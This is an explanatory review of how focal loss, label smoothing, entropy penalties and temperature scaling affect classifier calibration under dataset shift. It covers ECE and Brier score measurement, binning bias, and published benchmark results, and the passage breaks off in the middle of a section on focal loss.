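# Do focal loss, label smoothing and calibration penalties keep a classifier calibrated under dataset shift?

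## What do calibration and dataset shift mean, and how are they measured?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which give each answer a confidence between 0 and 1 that people tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Dataset shift means that the data a network is used on differ from the data it was trained on, for example because a hospital has replaced its scanner.

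Several changes to the training loss aim to improve calibration. Label smoothing softens the training labels, focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies correctly with high probability, and penalties such as maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) add an estimate of miscalibration to the loss. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on data without shift. The benefit may not carry over to shifted data, and whether it does depends partly on the calibration measure.

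### Logits, confidence and cross-entropy

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the first class, with confidence 0.67.

The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. The loss here is 0.41 if the first class is true and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

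Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If a certain kind of blurry picture turns out to be a cat 70% of the time and a dog otherwise, predicting 0.7 for cat gives an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for predicting 0.9 and 0.69 for predicting 0.5. In theory, then, minimising cross-entropy should be enough to produce calibrated probabilities. However, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed on image and text data that large networks trained this way on a finite training set come out overconfident.

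### Expected calibration error

Perfect calibration means that, for every value *p*, predictions made at confidence *p* are right a fraction *p* of the time. Nobody can check this directly on a finite test set, because almost no two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual way round is to sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the result:

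$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *M* is the number of bins, and |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin *m*. For each bin, acc is the share of its predictions that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, and most later work has done the same.

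Suppose a network makes 200 predictions: 100 at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. If all 100 predictions at 0.9 had been right, the ECE would also have been 0.05, because the formula takes the absolute value of the gap. Losses that lower confidence can overshoot and make a network underconfident, and the ECE alone doesn't distinguish this from overconfidence.

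A worse problem with ECE is that a useless model can score perfectly. Suppose a ten-class model always gives every class a probability of 0.1, and the test set has equally many images of each class. If ties go to the first class, the model's accuracy is 10%, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is near 0. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a less contrived-looking example. On a set of seven cats, two dogs and a toad, a model that always predicts "cat" at 0.7 has an ECE of exactly 0. ECE also ignores every probability except the highest. If two models give "no creature" the same top probability, ECE treats them the same even if one puts the remainder on "person" and the other on "animal", a difference that matters for a self-driving car.

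### The Brier score

For these reasons careful studies report a second number, the Brier score. It is the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot true label (1 for the true class, 0 for the others):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

where p_ik is the probability given to class *k* on input *i*, y_ik is 1 if that class is the true one and 0 otherwise, and *K* is the number of classes. Lower is better.

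The model that always gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a Brier score of (0.9)² + 9 × (0.1)² = 0.90. A ten-class model that is right 90% of the time, gives its predicted class 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly also has an ECE of 0, but its Brier score is 0.19. The Brier score is a proper loss, so a model can't get the best expected score by ignoring informative inputs. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that ECE is not a proper loss, since a model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input is calibrated but uninformative.

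The same paper gives the standard breakdown of the Brier score as reliability plus uncertainty minus resolution. Reliability measures calibration, uncertainty depends only on the mix of labels, and resolution measures how far individual predictions depart from the overall class frequencies. The always-0.1 model has perfect reliability and no resolution.

The price of including resolution is that the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration. A loss that happens to make a network more accurate on blurred photographs will lower its Brier score even if its confidence is no more honest than before. Hence the habit of reporting both, which Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, follow throughout. (Scales vary between papers. The formula that Ovadia and colleagues print divides by the number of classes, but the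 values in their tables, up to 0.94 on the thousand-class ImageNet, can only come from the undivided sum.)

### The bias that binning causes

Binning makes the measured ECE differ systematically from the true calibration error, and it can push the number either way.

Chance variation biases measured ECE upward. If a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions at confidence 0.8, eight are right on average, but the actual number varies. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap in each bin, so these deviations don't cancel. The expected gap is about 0.10 with ten predictions in the bin and about 0.01 with a thousand. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences were distributed like those of a real network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With 200 samples and 15 equal-width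 bins, the measured ECE was consistently well above zero. The bias was largest for models with the least real miscalibration, which is a problem when methods are compared by how close their ECE is to zero.

Binning can push the measured ECE down because it averages errors within each bin. If half a bin's predictions are overconfident and half are underconfident, their errors offset each other before the absolute value is taken. With unlimited data, the binned ECE can never exceed the true value, but it can fall far below it (*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, 2026). *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example with two inputs, one with label 0 and one with label 1. The model gives label 1 a probability just under 1/2 on the first input and just over 1/2 on the second. With an odd number of bins, both predictions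 land in the middle bin and the ECE is 0. With an even number, they land in separate bins and the ECE is about 1/2.

Real data are less extreme, but the choice of bins still matters. Pavlovic gives an example of nine predictions whose ECE is 0.10 with five bins and 0.18 with ten bins that each include their upper edge. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of predictions give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. In their simulation with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, detecting a true miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with under 500 samples only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so an ECE of 1% or 2% on it is hard to distinguish from zero, and a ranking of losses based on such differences deserves little weight.

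Better estimators exist. For example, *V-ECE* (2026) proposes fitting the correction on one part of the data and scoring it on another, so that noise in the fit can only lower the estimate. But equal-width binning is still the usual choice, and nearly every published comparison of calibration losses uses some form of binned ECE.

### Temperature scaling

Anyone who wants better calibration can also leave training alone and correct the probabilities afterwards. This is post-hoc calibration: it uses held-out labelled data and leaves the network's weights as they are. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all logits *z* by a single number *T*, the temperature:

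$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

With *T* = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. With *T* = 0.5, it rises to 0.87. One picks the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same.

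Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible corrections and found that adjusting its single parameter was usually enough. It reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes of small images), and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. On Reuters news articles, where the ECE was already 0.85%, temperature scaling did not improve it.

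A new training loss requires retraining the network and perhaps tuning an extra setting, so it should beat plain cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling, not just uncorrected cross-entropy. It might do so under dataset shift, because the held-out and test data then come from different distributions, while Guo and colleagues assume they come from the same one.

### Three kinds of shifted test data

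Test data are "clean" if they come from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers use "shift" for at least three kinds of departure from that distribution, and results for one kind may not hold for another.

**Corrupted data** are clean images that a program has damaged, with the labels unchanged. The standard collection comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). They applied 15 types of noise, blur, weather effect and digital distortion to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity, for 75 damaged versions of each image. They also released smaller sets built the same way from CIFAR-10 and other data. These images are meant only for testing, not for training. The severity levels let researchers measure how calibration changes as the damage increases.

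**Out-of-domain data** have the same classes as the training data but come from another source. The eight tasks of Roschewitz and colleagues include mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different staining protocol, and a set where the network trains on photographs and is tested on images in other styles. Such shifts can also change the mix of classes, as they do in four of the eight tasks. For example, a disease may be more common in the new hospital. Roschewitz and colleagues chose real shifts because findings on synthetic corruptions do not always hold on realistic shifts.

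**Unknown-class inputs** belong to none of the classes the model was trained on. An example is a photograph of a house number shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose classes are animals and vehicles.

On corrupted and out-of-domain data, every input still belongs to one of the classes, so ECE and the Brier score work as before. They don't work on inputs from unknown classes, where every prediction is wrong and ECE is simply the average confidence. A ten-class softmax always gives a confidence of at least 0.1, so no ten-class network could reach an ECE of zero on these inputs. It is more useful to test whether the model's confidence separates them from familiar inputs. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one. An AUROC of 50% is chance.

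### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration under shift. They compared a plain network, and the same network with temperature scaling fitted on clean data, against methods that average over several models. These methods were an ensemble of ten separately trained networks; dropout, which averages many predictions made with random units switched off; variational methods, which learn a distribution over the weights instead of single values; and versions that need less computation because they treat only the last layer this way. The data covered images, text, advertising clicks and bacterial genomes. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 corruption types at five severities.

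Accuracy and calibration both got worse as corruption grew, whatever the method. The table gives the median and upper quartile (the value a quarter of the versions exceeded) of the ECE across the shifted versions of three datasets. The third dataset, Criteo, consists of advertising records in which the researchers replaced category labels at random.

| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile | Criteo median | Criteo upper quartile |
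| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling still improved calibration on shifted images. The scaled network's ECE was low on clean and mildly corrupted images and rose steeply with severity, but it stayed well below that of the unscaled network. On CIFAR-10, the upper-quartile ECE was 0.180 with temperature scaling and 0.288 without it. Ensembles did better but needed ten times as much training. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave a higher ECE and a worse Brier score than no correction.

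The climb probably happens because a temperature fitted on clean data closes only the gap between confidence and accuracy on clean data. When blur or noise cuts accuracy more than confidence, a new gap opens, and the old temperature is too small to close it.

Temperature scaling produced the most spread-out probabilities of any method when CIFAR-10 networks were shown house numbers, which belong to none of their classes. This does not show that the house numbers became easier to separate from familiar images, because a temperature above 1 spreads out the probabilities for both.

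Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on clean data does not usually lead to better calibration under shift. Their benchmark did not include label smoothing, focal loss, MMCE or an entropy penalty (a training term that rewards spread-out probabilities). The finding therefore gives reason to suspect, but does not show, that the same is true of these losses, though people often quote it against calibration methods in general. Roschewitz and colleagues later tested label smoothing, focal loss and an entropy penalty, but not MMCE, on their eight real shifts.

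## How does label smoothing hold confidence down?

An ordinary training label assigns probability 1 to the true class and 0 to every other class. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum only if the network also outputs exactly 1 for the true class, which with softmax requires that class's logit to be infinitely far above the rest. So raising the network's confidence lowers the loss even on training images it already classifies correctly.

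Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced label smoothing to stop this in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. They wanted to improve accuracy rather than calibration, and the error of their ImageNet classifier fell by only about 0.2 percentage points.

### The smoothed target

Label smoothing keeps the cross-entropy formula and changes the label. It takes a small share ε of the probability and spreads it evenly over all *K* classes:

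$$q'_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,q_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Here q_k is the original one-hot label. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the true class gets a target of 0.91 and each wrong class gets 0.01.

A second convention spreads ε over only the *K* − 1 wrong classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the correct class then gets 0.9 and each wrong class about 0.011. People mix the two conventions up. For example, *FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) describes the share as going to the remaining classes, but its formula divides it among all of them. The conventions differ only in the scale of ε. With ten classes, ε = 0.1 over all classes gives the same targets as ε = 0.09 over the wrong ones.

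The loss on a training example is now lowest when the network outputs 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a fully fitted example has a gap of ln 91 ≈ 4.5 between the correct logit and each of the others. Plain cross-entropy drives this gap towards infinity. With a thousand classes and the same ε, the gap under label smoothing is about 9.1.

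The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the output probability minus the target. With the plain label, the gradient for the true class is *p* − 1, which is negative at any confidence below 1, so training raises that logit. With the smoothed label, the target is 0.91 and the gradient is *p* − 0.91, so at a confidence of 0.97 the gradient is +0.06 and training lowers the logit.

### An ideal network would be underconfident

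Suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to class *k* with probability η_k. Averaged over those inputs, the smoothed target for class *k* is (1 − ε)η_k + ε/*K*. The expected loss is the cross-entropy against this average target, and cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target. The best possible output is therefore

$$p^*_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\eta_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

For the blurry picture that is a cat 70% of the time and a dog otherwise, a ten-class network trained with ε = 0.1 should output 0.64 for cat, 0.28 for dog and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes. The true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so label smoothing is not a proper loss. The order of the classes stays the same, and with it the prediction. But even an ideal network is underconfident on its top class by

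$$\eta - p^* = \varepsilon\left(\eta - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Label smoothing lowers confidence by 0.06 for the blurry picture and 0.09 for an unmistakable one. An ideal ten-class network with 95% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.1) = 8.5%, all of it from underconfidence.

Label smoothing can still improve calibration because real networks trained with cross-entropy are overconfident, and smoothing's bias toward underconfidence offsets this. How well the two errors cancel depends on ε, which is set before training.

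In *The Devil is in the Margin* (2022), Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues varied ε for a 50-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Accuracy stayed between 65.0% and 65.8%. The last column gives the ECE of an ideal network with the same accuracy, calculated with the formula above.

| ε | Measured ECE | ECE of an ideal network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.73% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 3.17% | 3.3% |
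| 0.1 | 6.53% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 12.05% | 13.0% |
| 0.3 | 18.04% | 19.5% |

From ε = 0.1 upwards, nearly all the measured error looks like the underconfidence built into the target. The measured error also closely matches that underconfidence at small ε, but this is probably partly luck, because the unsmoothed network was slightly overconfident and that should have cancelled some of the effect. This network was slightly better calibrated than plain cross-entropy at ε = 0.05 and clearly worse at ε = 0.1.

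### The pull towards uniform, and the entropy penalty

Szegedy and colleagues also split the smoothed loss into two parts. Write H(*a*, *b*) for the cross-entropy of output *b* against target *a*, and *u* for the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/*K*. Then

$$H(q',p) = (1-\varepsilon)\,H(q,p) + \varepsilon\,H(u,p)$$

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy. The second equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*u*‖*p*), which is zero when *p* equals the uniform distribution *u* and positive otherwise. Label smoothing therefore adds a penalty to cross-entropy for predictions that differ from uniform. This penalty grows without bound as the probability of any class goes to zero, which keeps the logit gap finite.

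Szegedy and colleagues mentioned the entropy of the output as a similar but not equivalent measure, and had not tried it. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, did. Their loss is

$$L = -\ln p_y - \beta\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where *y* is the true class and β sets the strength. Entropy H(*p*) is largest when all classes are equally likely, so subtracting it rewards spread-out outputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained with dropout gave probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1, while networks trained with label smoothing or the entropy penalty gave smoother ones.

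The entropy penalty also measures distance from the uniform distribution *u*, but it uses KL(*p*‖*u*) where label smoothing uses KL(*u*‖*p*). *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister et al., 2020) shows that KL(*p*‖*u*) is the negative entropy of *p* plus a constant, and treats the entropy penalty as a limiting case of a wider family of penalties.

The direction matters because KL(*p*‖*u*) is bounded. It can't exceed ln *K*, which is 2.3 for ten classes. The gradients show the consequence:

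- Label smoothing adds ε(q_k − 1/*K*) to the cross-entropy gradient on logit *k*, where q_k is the original label. For every wrong class this is −ε/*K*, a small upward push that stays the same however low the probability of the class.
- The entropy penalty adds β p_k(ln p_k + H(*p*)). The factor p_k makes the push vanish for a class with almost no probability.

For an image whose label is certain, the penalty with β = 0.1 balances cross-entropy at a logit gap of about 10, compared with 4.5 for label smoothing with ε = 0.1.

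The two penalties can be used together, since they add and both are lowest at the uniform distribution. Roschewitz and colleagues combined them because of what they call the penalties' symmetric effects, with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1 on all their datasets. The table gives the probability that an ideal ten-class network would assign to "cat" with those settings.

| Loss | Certainly a cat | Cat 70%, dog 30% |
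| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.70 |
| Label smoothing | 0.955 | 0.67 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.9996 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.64 |

On its own, the entropy penalty barely changes the output for the certain image. Adding it to label smoothing lowers the output from 0.955 to 0.92, because smoothing has already given the wrong classes enough probability for the entropy term to have an effect. This may be why the entropy penalty often does little by itself. In *ACLS*, Park, Noh and colleagues (2023) measured an ECE on ImageNet of 8.63% with the entropy penalty, 9.10% with plain cross-entropy and 2.33% with label smoothing.

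### The 2019 calibration experiments

People had used label smoothing to improve accuracy for several years before Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) measured its effect on calibration in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*. They trained networks on plain and smoothed labels, and applied temperature scaling to those trained on plain labels. They used two image datasets and an English-to-German translation task, in which the network predicts the next word or word fragment and the classes are the around 32,000 fragments in its vocabulary.

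| Task and network | Plain cross-entropy | With temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.1% (*T* = 1.9) | 2.4% (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% (*T* = 1.4) | 3.5% (ε = 0.1) |
| Translation, Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% (*T* = 1.13) | 1.9% (ε = 0.1) |

The figures are ECE with 15 bins. For CIFAR-100 they come from 10,000 images held out from the training set, and for translation from about 10,000 predictions, each made with the correct preceding words.

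Label smoothing removed most of the overconfidence in all three cases, and people have cited the paper for that ever since. It did not beat temperature scaling in any of them. The differences between the two methods on CIFAR-100 and translation are too small to mean much with 10,000 predictions. The ImageNet difference is larger, but Müller and colleagues had not tuned ε much there.

The translation results also show why ECE shouldn't be the only measure of a network's probabilities. The smoothed network produced better translations by BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations, but its average cross-entropy on the correct next words was worse than the plain network's at every temperature tested. This is probably because label smoothing reserves a share ε of the probability for the whole vocabulary, even when the next word is obvious. Cross-entropy is a proper loss and penalizes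 this, while ECE uses only the top probability.

Müller and colleagues also plotted the activations of the last hidden layer. With plain labels, each class formed a broad cluster, and some of its images lay closer to a particular other class. With smoothed labels, the clusters were tight and roughly equally far apart, because the target for every wrong class is the same. This erased information about which other classes an image resembles, and the researchers found that networks trained with smoothed labels made worse teachers for distillation.

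### A margin before the penalty starts

Liu and colleagues objected that label smoothing never stops pushing the logits together. They proved that KL(*u*‖*p*) stays within a constant of the average logit distance, where the logit distances are the gaps between the largest logit and each of the others. The penalty therefore grows roughly linearly with these gaps. It pushes about as hard on a gap of 2 as on a gap of 12, and always towards the useless solution in which all logits are equal. Liu and colleagues argued that focal loss and the entropy penalty have the same flaw.

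Their margin-based label smoothing penalises only the part of a gap that exceeds a margin *m*:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - m\bigr)$$

With λ fixed at 0.1, choosing the margin *m* on held-out data gave 6 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, a margin of 10 gave an ECE of 1.64%, compared with 2.50% for a margin of zero, which approximates ordinary label smoothing.

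The margin brings the output that minimizes the loss much closer to the true probabilities. With ten classes and *m* = 6, an ideal network gives an unmistakable cat 0.98 and an image with a 70% chance of being a cat 0.69. Ordinary smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives 0.91 and 0.64. The loss still isn't proper, but it lowers the most extreme predictions and barely changes ambiguous ones.

### Adaptive smoothing

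Park and colleagues showed that most calibration losses change the target in the gradient, which is the output minus the target, and that they differ in how much and when they change it. The table lists what the smoothing losses add to the gradient for a correctly classified image. A positive number means that training lowers the logit.

| Loss | Added for the predicted class | Added for each other class |
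| --- | --- | --- |
| Label smoothing | ε(1 − 1/*K*) | −ε/*K* |
| Margin-based | λ × number of classes beyond the margin | −λ if beyond the margin, otherwise 0 |
| ACLS | 0.1 × excess over the margin | −0.01 × excess over the margin |
| FedLAS with label smoothing | as label smoothing, with ε set per image | as label smoothing, with ε set per image |

The margin-based row differs from the derivation by Park and colleagues, who get zero for the predicted class. They argue that the method leaves overconfidence in place because it never lowers that class's target, and Bahavan and colleagues repeat the criticism. The derivation seems to drop a term. The penalty depends only on differences between logits, so its gradients over all classes must sum to zero, and any upward push on the other logits comes with an equal downward push on the top one.

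Park and colleagues' loss, ACLS (adaptive and conditional label smoothing), keeps the margin but makes the push proportional to how far the logit gap exceeds it. With a margin of 10, a class 11 below the top logit gets a push of 0.01 and a class 14 below gets 0.04, while the margin-based loss gives both the same push. For the predicted class, the gap is measured from the lowest logit. ACLS can occasionally push the top logit below the runner-up, which happened to 0.29% of training images in the last epoch on Tiny-ImageNet.

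FedLAS changes the amount of smoothing for each image. It treats the size of the network's last-layer activations as a sign of confidence, compares it with a running average, and uses the result to set ε between zero and twice its usual value. A small extra network determines whether strong activations should mean more smoothing, to curb overconfidence, or less, to counter underconfidence. This extra network is trained only on the training images, so it isn't obvious how it would learn to recognise underconfidence on new ones.

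Bahavan and colleagues ran the smoothing losses under one protocol, averaging three runs each, and took the other figures from earlier work. These are ECEs for a 50-layer network:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 5.85% | 13.59% | 3.73% |
| Cross-entropy and temperature scaling | 3.68% | 2.93% | 1.63% |
| Label smoothing | 3.59% | 5.42% | 2.56% |
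| Margin-based smoothing | 1.21% | 5.00% | 1.45% |
| ACLS | 2.32% | 7.05% | 1.37% |
| FedLAS with label smoothing | 1.29% | 4.29% | 1.77% |
| FedLAS with margin-based smoothing | 1.12% | 4.42% | 1.22% |

The newer losses improve on ordinary label smoothing in most cases, but their ranking is not robust. Park and colleagues had reported a calibration error of 1.12% for ACLS on CIFAR-10, half of what the rerun gave. Temperature scaling beat every smoothing loss on CIFAR-100. Margin-based smoothing had a large advantage on CIFAR-10, but that advantage shrank when each bin held the same number of predictions, with an error of 3.34% against 3.67% for temperature scaling.

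Bahavan and colleagues also split ECE into an overconfident and an underconfident part. Plain cross-entropy had almost no underconfidence. Label smoothing and its margin-based version reduced overconfidence but added underconfidence, which the formula for the best output implies for ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-100, margin-based smoothing had an ECE of 5.00%, made up of 2.62 points of overconfidence and 2.38 of underconfidence. Networks trained with either smoothing loss were also worse at telling unknown-class inputs from familiar ones than networks trained with plain cross-entropy.

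All these calibration figures come from clean data. Liu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet properly investigated how label smoothing, focal loss and their own method behave under dataset shift.

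## How does focal loss hold confidence down?

Focal loss keeps the training target at 1 but weakens the push towards it as the network gets closer, whereas label smoothing lowers the target itself. Lin, Goyal and colleagues designed focal loss in 2017 for object detection, where easy background regions far outnumber the objects. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues argued that it also improves calibration. They began by looking at how overconfidence develops during training.

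### Overconfidence late in training

They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy for 350 epochs (passes through the training images), cutting the learning rate tenfold after epochs 150 and 250. After epoch 150, the average cross-entropy on the test images and ECE both began to rise. The cross-entropy rose only on test images that the network got wrong, and kept falling on those it got right. The predicted probabilities became more concentrated in both groups, so the network was growing more confident in its wrong answers.

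Mukhoti and colleagues attribute overconfidence to cross-entropy, which keeps pushing up confidence on the training images. Larger weights raise that confidence, but they also scale up the logits of test images the network misclassifies. Their network had reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 300, but it kept moving training images into the highest confidence bin.

A small experiment isolated the effect by fitting a linear classifier with two inputs to data with 10% of the labels flipped, once with cross-entropy and once with focal loss. Both losses gave the same decision boundary, but the cross-entropy weights grew much larger. Almost all of the cross-entropy classifier's mistakes had a confidence above 0.9, while the focal-loss classifier made its mistakes with much lower confidence.

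Stopping the cross-entropy network's training early, at the epoch with the lowest held-out ECE, improved its test ECE but significantly increased its test error.

### The loss and its gradient

For an image whose true class gets probability *p*, focal loss is

$$L_{FL} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p$$

The parameter γ is zero or positive, and γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 3, the factor in front of the logarithm is 0.42 at *p* = 0.25 and 0.001 at *p* = 0.9.

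That factor itself changes with *p*, so the effect on training only shows up in the derivative:

$$\frac{dL_{FL}}{dp} = -\frac{1}{p}\Bigl[(1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p\Bigr] = -\frac{1}{p}\;g(p,\gamma)$$

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to *p* is −1/*p*. The weights affect the loss only through *p*, so by the chain rule, the focal gradient for an image is the cross-entropy gradient times *g*. Mukhoti and colleagues state this for the last layer, but the argument holds for every layer. The table gives *g* for four values of γ.

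| Probability of the true class | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 | γ = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.00006 | 0.0000008 |

With γ = 3, an image whose correct class has a predicted probability *p* of 0.25 produces about the same gradient as it would under cross-entropy. At *p* = 0.9, the gradient is about 260 times smaller than under cross-entropy. The ratio of the focal loss gradient to the cross-entropy gradient, *g*, is roughly (1 + γ)(1 − *p*)^γ when *p* is close to 1.

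The weights of the CIFAR-10 networks were consistent with this. Early in training, the last layer's weights were larger under focal loss than under cross-entropy, because *g* is above 1 for images with low probabilities. Between epochs 150 and 250, when cross-entropy networks start to become miscalibrated, the weights became smaller under focal loss than under cross-entropy.

The factor *g* is never negative, so focal loss, unlike label smoothing, never pushes a correct logit back down.

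### The entropy bound

Mukhoti and colleagues also explain focal loss through entropy. For γ of at least 1, they prove that

$$L_{FL} \;\geq\; KL(q\,\|\,p) - \gamma\,H(p)$$

where *q* is the one-hot label, *p* is now the whole vector of predicted probabilities and H is its entropy. The proof starts from Bernoulli's inequality, (1 − *p*)^γ ≥ 1 − γ*p*. The right-hand side is cross-entropy with an entropy penalty of strength γ, so they conclude that training with focal loss raises the entropy of the predictions while fitting the labels.

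The bound is too loose to explain much of how focal loss holds confidence down. Its right-hand side is negative once the true class has a probability above 1/γ, while focal loss is never below zero. With γ = 3, the inequality is therefore uninformative for any image whose true class has a probability above 1/3, which covers most training images for most of training. The two sides also have different minima. With two classes and a one-hot label, cross-entropy with an entropy penalty of strength 3 is lowest when the true class has a probability of 0.63, while focal loss is lowest at 1.

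### The ideal output is underconfident

Suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to class A with probability η and otherwise to class B, and the network gives class A probability *q*. The expected focal loss is

$$R(q) = -\eta\,(1-q)^{\gamma}\ln q \;-\; (1-\eta)\,q^{\gamma}\ln(1-q)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{g(1-q,\gamma)}{g(q,\gamma)}$$

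A proper loss would have its minimum at *q* = η. With focal loss, the last fraction is greater than 1 whenever *q* is above 0.5, so the best *q* is lower than the true probability η.

| True probability | Best output, γ = 1 | Best output, γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Focal loss keeps the classes in the same order, so it doesn't harm the ideal network's accuracy. It lowers confidence much more than label smoothing does. With two classes and a true probability of 0.9, label smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the ideal network's confidence to 0.86, while focal loss with γ = 3 lowers it to 0.65.

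Mukhoti and colleagues correctly note that focal loss isn't proper in general, but that with one-hot labels its minimum is where the output equals the label, at a probability of 1. Each blurry photograph in the training set has a single label, cat or dog. If a network can tell every training image apart, it can fit each one separately, and the best output for every image is a probability of 1 for its label. But a network that has to treat similar images alike is fitting a mixture of labels, and the table applies.

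Large networks that reach 100% training accuracy are closer to the first situation, and their confidence stays down mainly because it approaches 1 slowly. In an idealised two-class case where the logit gap of one image moves freely along its gradient, focal loss with γ = 3 widens the gap from 0 to only about 2.6 (a confidence of 0.93) in the time cross-entropy takes to widen it to 8 (a confidence of 0.9997). In the long run, the gap grows 1 + γ times more slowly under focal loss than under cross-entropy.

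### A proper loss behind a confidence-raising map

Komisarenko and Kull, in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (2024), turn the mismatch between the best output and the true probability into an explanation. They prove that focal loss equals a proper loss applied to probabilities that have first passed through a fixed map. In terms of the factor *g*, the map is

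$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{q_j/g(q_j,\gamma)}{\sum_k q_k/g(q_k,\gamma)}$$

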